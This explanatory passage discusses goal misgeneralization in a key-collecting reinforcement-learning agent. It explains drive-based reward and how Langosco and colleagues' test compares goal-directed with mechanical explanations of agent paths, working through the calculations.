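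"Drive" can also mean something closer to hunger. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents have built-in needs that grow back over time, and they earn reward by reducing a drive that grows with the square of each need. If a need with a weight of 1 falls from 3 to 1, the drive falls from 9 to 1 and the agent earns 8. Reducing the need from 1 to 0 earns only 1 more, and the agent can then earn nothing from that need until it grows back. The key-collecting agent had no such built-in need, and it kept collecting keys even after it had enough.

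Both meanings suggest that the behavior is directed at something. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization includes a test that compares goal-directed and mechanical explanations of a path. The test could in principle check whether the behavior is goal-directed, but they ran it only on scripted paths in a simple grid, not on the key-collecting agent or any other trained agent.

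Under each goal-directed explanation, the agent is heading for one particular square and takes the best route there, apart from some random moves. The researchers averaged over every possible rate of randomness. Each mechanical explanation is a fixed rule that sets the agent's move based only on whether the square ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. With four possible moves for each of these four cases, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules without randomness, including "move up at a wall and right everywhere else."

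For paths to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithm of the probability averaged 14.1 under the goal-directed explanations and 30 under the mechanical ones. A lower value means a better fit. If the logarithms are natural, the gap of 15.9 means the goal-directed explanations made such a path about 8 million times as likely. For the random path, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favors the mechanical explanations.

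The calculation would be much harder for the key agent. Each possible goal in the grid is a single square, whereas in a maze with eight keys and four chests, a goal could assign a different value to each of the almost 4,000 combinations of collected keys and opened chests that the agent could reach. The mechanical rules would also need to change, because a rule that depends only on the next square can't find a key around a corner, so nearly any competent agent would look goal-directed by comparison.

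If the researchers allowed richer rules, they would have to decide whether to count "walk to the nearest key in the picture" as a goal or as a fixed response to an image, and the result of the test would depend on that choice. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible starting weights for the possible goals are generally hard to choose and that dividing everything into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive.

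A smaller calculation would avoid having to decide whether to call the behavior a drive. Researchers could compare how well a few candidate descriptions, such as "nearest key first," "all the keys, then all the chests" and "only as many keys as there are chests," predict the agent's choices where routes fork. If one description gave the agent's actual choice a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 forks and another gave it 0.6, the whole sequence of choices would be about 3,300 times as likely under the first. This would identify the best description on the list.
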